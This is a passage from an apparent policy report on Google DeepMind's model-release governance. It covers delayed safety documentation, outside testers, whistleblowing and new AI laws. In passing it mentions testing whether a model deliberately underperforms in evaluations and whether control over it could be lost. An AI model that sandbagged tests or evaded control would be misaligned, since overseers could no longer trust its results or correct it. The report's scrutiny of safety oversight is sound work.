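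The result at Anthropic could depend on which argument the executives chose. If they relied mainly on the rival's model, the board and the trust would both have to approve. If they argued that Anthropic's own safeguards were good enough, the chief executive could decide and inform both afterwards. An executive who expected the board to object would therefore have a reason to avoid the argument about rivals.

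Google DeepMind's staff would prepare a residual risk assessment and a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. If the governance function rejected the safety case, Google DeepMind could not release the model without breaking its published rules. That would protect the public better than Meta's rules do, provided that the function's members were not the executives pressing for the launch. The function could instead count the rival's model in favour of release and accept the risk. Staff could then escalate their objection, but Google has not published who would hear the objection or whether the launch would be delayed. Whether or not the model was released, Google could keep developing it and using it internally, as long as the company judged the security adequate.

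Google's staff could also report the executives. The institute gave Google's whistleblowing policy full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and for covering pressure to deploy a model despite worrying risks. Its reviewers thought the company's record on dissent fell short of the policy, citing complaints of retaliation. Even a well-handled complaint might not help in time, since an investigation can easily take longer than a week.

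On 30 September 2026, Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision is good evidence that Google will delay a full launch for safety reasons. It would show that an internal body can stop a release only if that body had imposed the restriction against the executives' wishes. The executives may well have wanted the restriction themselves, since a dangerous release could bring lawsuits and new regulation.

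## Whether anyone outside the company can check it

Outsiders learn about Google's safety reviews mostly from the documents it publishes with each model. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a safety document.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google opened the model to the public on 25 March as an "experimental" release. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests, used such releases to collect feedback, and would publish a model card at the full launch. But TIME reported that Google had by then given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. A spokesperson had promised a report on 2 April, and a week later Fortune (2025) found that no card had appeared.

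The six-page card came on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and said little about safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" on X, according to Fortune. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing particular tests. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

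Critics measured this against the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The text archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes promises to assess a model's risks before deploying it, publicly report its capabilities and limitations, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks.

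On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They did so in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI. The signatories wanted Google to do three things:

- treat any model the public can use as deployed, whatever its label
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
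- name the government bodies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

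Google has a reasonable defence on timing, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing reports on individual models. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The text also singles out a company's home government, which for Google is the United States government. In *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks.

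Their complaint about outsiders' involvement is stronger. In April, Google did not answer journalists' questions about government testing, and it confirmed the British institute's role only in August, five months after the release. The institute's tests also came too late to influence the decision to release the model in March.

The case shows that journalists and lawmakers can get information out of Google, but only slowly, and that Google faces no penalty for delay. It reveals almost nothing about the councils. Google mentioned neither the AGI Safety Council nor the Responsibility and Safety Council in its public replies, although its framework still named both at the time. The late model card is consistent with the councils having reviewed complete test results while the paperwork lagged, but also with staff having treated an experimental release as too minor for a full review.

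### Documentation of later models

Google has since published its safety documents faster and in more detail. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025, the day subscribers got the model, so the improvement may have begun before the lawmakers wrote.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report on its tests under the framework that same month. Google says the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more essential information than earlier cards. In the report, Google says it chose the weapons scenarios it worried about using published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. It concedes that its estimates of the possible harm are "highly uncertain".

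Google published less about its testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), released in February, refers readers to the previous model's report for details of the tests. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to the model between the final safety tests and the release, and that the card did not mention them. It also said it considered Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship model for the purposes of the framework.

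Google decides for itself which updates are too small to need a full report, though reporting fully on every small update would take time that safety staff could spend on testing. Bankston raised a similar worry in 2025, when Google said it would publish full reports only "once per model family". According to Fortune, he pointed out that versions adapted for tasks such as coding can behave very differently from the original.

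In mid-October 2026, two weeks after restricting access to Gemini 4 Argon, Google explained its precautions in a post titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, covers training, safeguards, monitoring after launch and each main category of risk. The part on weapons includes passages on independent testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. Early users may have had Argon for some days before the report appeared, but the general public did not.

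The report on Argon cannot show whether its successor, Carbon, is safe. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the new model on 28 October, and Google describes it as its strongest. Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers got access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). If Google applied its reasoning about Gemini 3.1 Pro to Carbon, it could rely on tests of a weaker model.

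### Outside testing and external audit

An outside tester examines a model, for instance by trying to make it explain how to grow a dangerous virus, while an external auditor examines the company. The auditor would check whether the test results reached the people who approved the release, and whether those people applied the published thresholds and recorded their reasons. The two examinations can give different results, because a company can ignore its own rules and still release a harmless model, or follow weak rules exactly and release a dangerous one.

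Outside groups test Google's models, but there is no known external audit. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro again included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The testing covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

Google gave at least one tester between two and three weeks of continuous access. Testers could send the model more queries than ordinary customers can, up to a cap, and Google did not log their queries or the model's answers. It also switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. However, it did not report giving anyone a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI and Meta both reported doing so. Without such a version, testers may underestimate what a model could do for someone who found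 a way around its refusals.

Google pays its testers. It told the institute that it checks them for commercial and governance ties to the company, and that payment never depends on their conclusions. The institute's reviewers still counted payment against the testers' independence. This is one of their weaker objections, because companies also pay their financial auditors and few specialists could afford weeks of unpaid work.

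The restrictions on publishing are more serious. Google summarises the testers' findings itself and has the "final say" over what goes into its model cards and technical reports. It reported no arrangement under which testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro could publish their own account, so if Google softened a tester's warning, the public would probably not find out. Anthropic and OpenAI let their testers publish after a company review, and OpenAI doesn't require prior approval for tests that outsiders run independently on a model after its release. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous.

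The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind has "no formal audit". This is accurate but hardly sets Google apart from its rivals. The institute found no outside experts who had checked the accuracy of any of the nine companies' own dangerous-capability tests on their flagship models. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit, although its framework does commit it to outside checks on whether it follows its procedures.

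### Whistleblowing

Employees can reveal information that a company would prefer not to show testers and auditors. For example, an employee could tell a regulator that executives had overruled a review council.

Google has no public whistleblowing policy, though its public code of conduct lists reporting channels and bans retaliation. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave its policy 5.6 out of 10 for quality, just below Anthropic's 5.7 and above OpenAI's 5.4, even though both rivals publish theirs. This is possible because the institute grades publication separately and bases the quality score partly on companies' answers to its survey.

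The quality score covers 29 items in five groups, and the groups appear to count equally. Google scored 8 for protecting whistleblowers, the best result of the nine companies, and 9 for provisions specific to AI safety. It got full marks for protecting staff who go to the media after internal and regulatory channels have failed, while Anthropic got zero. Google scored 2 for how easily the people covered can read the policy, but that is one of eight items in its group, so a perfect mark would raise the overall score by 0.2, to 5.8.

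Readers can learn little from the score about how the policy works in practice. Google scored zero on whether anonymous reporters can exchange messages with investigators, on whether it acknowledges reports within a week, and on every item about measuring and auditing the system. It answered this year's questions on whistleblowing with "No changes since last year", so the institute had to rely on older information. Secrecy also weakens some of the protections. The policy is an internal document, so the former employees and suppliers it covers may be unable to open it when they need it.

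Google's record is harder to judge. An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage at DeepMind has claimed at a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for expressing his opinions. In another British case, a senior sales employee claimed that Google had retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual misconduct, but the judge dismissed all her claims.

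Neither case concerns a disputed model release, so both are weak evidence about how Google would treat someone who reported a breach of the Frontier Safety Framework. The engineer's case could still deter colleagues, who may conclude that dissent is risky before the tribunal decides.

### What the law requires

Three American state laws and a European code now turn some of these voluntary practices into duties. The table compares these rules with the demands of the British lawmakers and the Future of Life Institute. It follows the institute's summary of the rules.

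| Rule | When it applies | Demands it meets | Demands it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety report by the day of release; a summary of outsiders' part in testing | Testing dates; external audit; independent power to stop a release |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same report and summary | The same three |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Annual external audit; the same report and summary | Independent power to stop a release; measurable risk thresholds |
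| EU Code of Practice | Google has signed | Independent testing with deep access; board-level or independent oversight of severe risks | A mandatory external audit; independent power to stop a release |

SB 53 addresses the main complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro by requiring a large developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A 22-day delay would now probably break the law, unless Google could persuade a court that an "experimental" release to the public is not a deployment. But the developer need only summarise the "extent" of outsiders' involvement, while the lawmakers wanted names and dates.

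California law also fills gaps in Google's whistleblowing policy. Developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They may not retaliate against covered staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Illinois has adopted the same protections.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, and both states require notice within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports help after something has gone wrong, but they don't show outsiders how a developer decided to release a model.

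The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent outsiders test a model for severe risks, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable tester. They must also give testers adequate access, and the code's examples include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That is more access than Google described for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The code lists publishing a whistleblowing policy only as an example of good practice, so Google can keep its policy private.

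Industry groups that represent Google or have ties to it opposed all three state laws. One of them, TechNet, argued that California's disclosure rules could expose trade secrets or make security weaknesses worse. Illinois's audit rules partly address that objection by letting companies publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The auditor will see the unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. For the first time, an outsider with a legal right to see internal evidence could check whether Google's "governance function" accepted a model's remaining risk before its release.

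The auditor, though, mainly checks whether Google met its obligations under its own framework. An auditor could confirm that the right body had approved every model and have no reason to object, even if that body consisted entirely of executives who wanted the launch.
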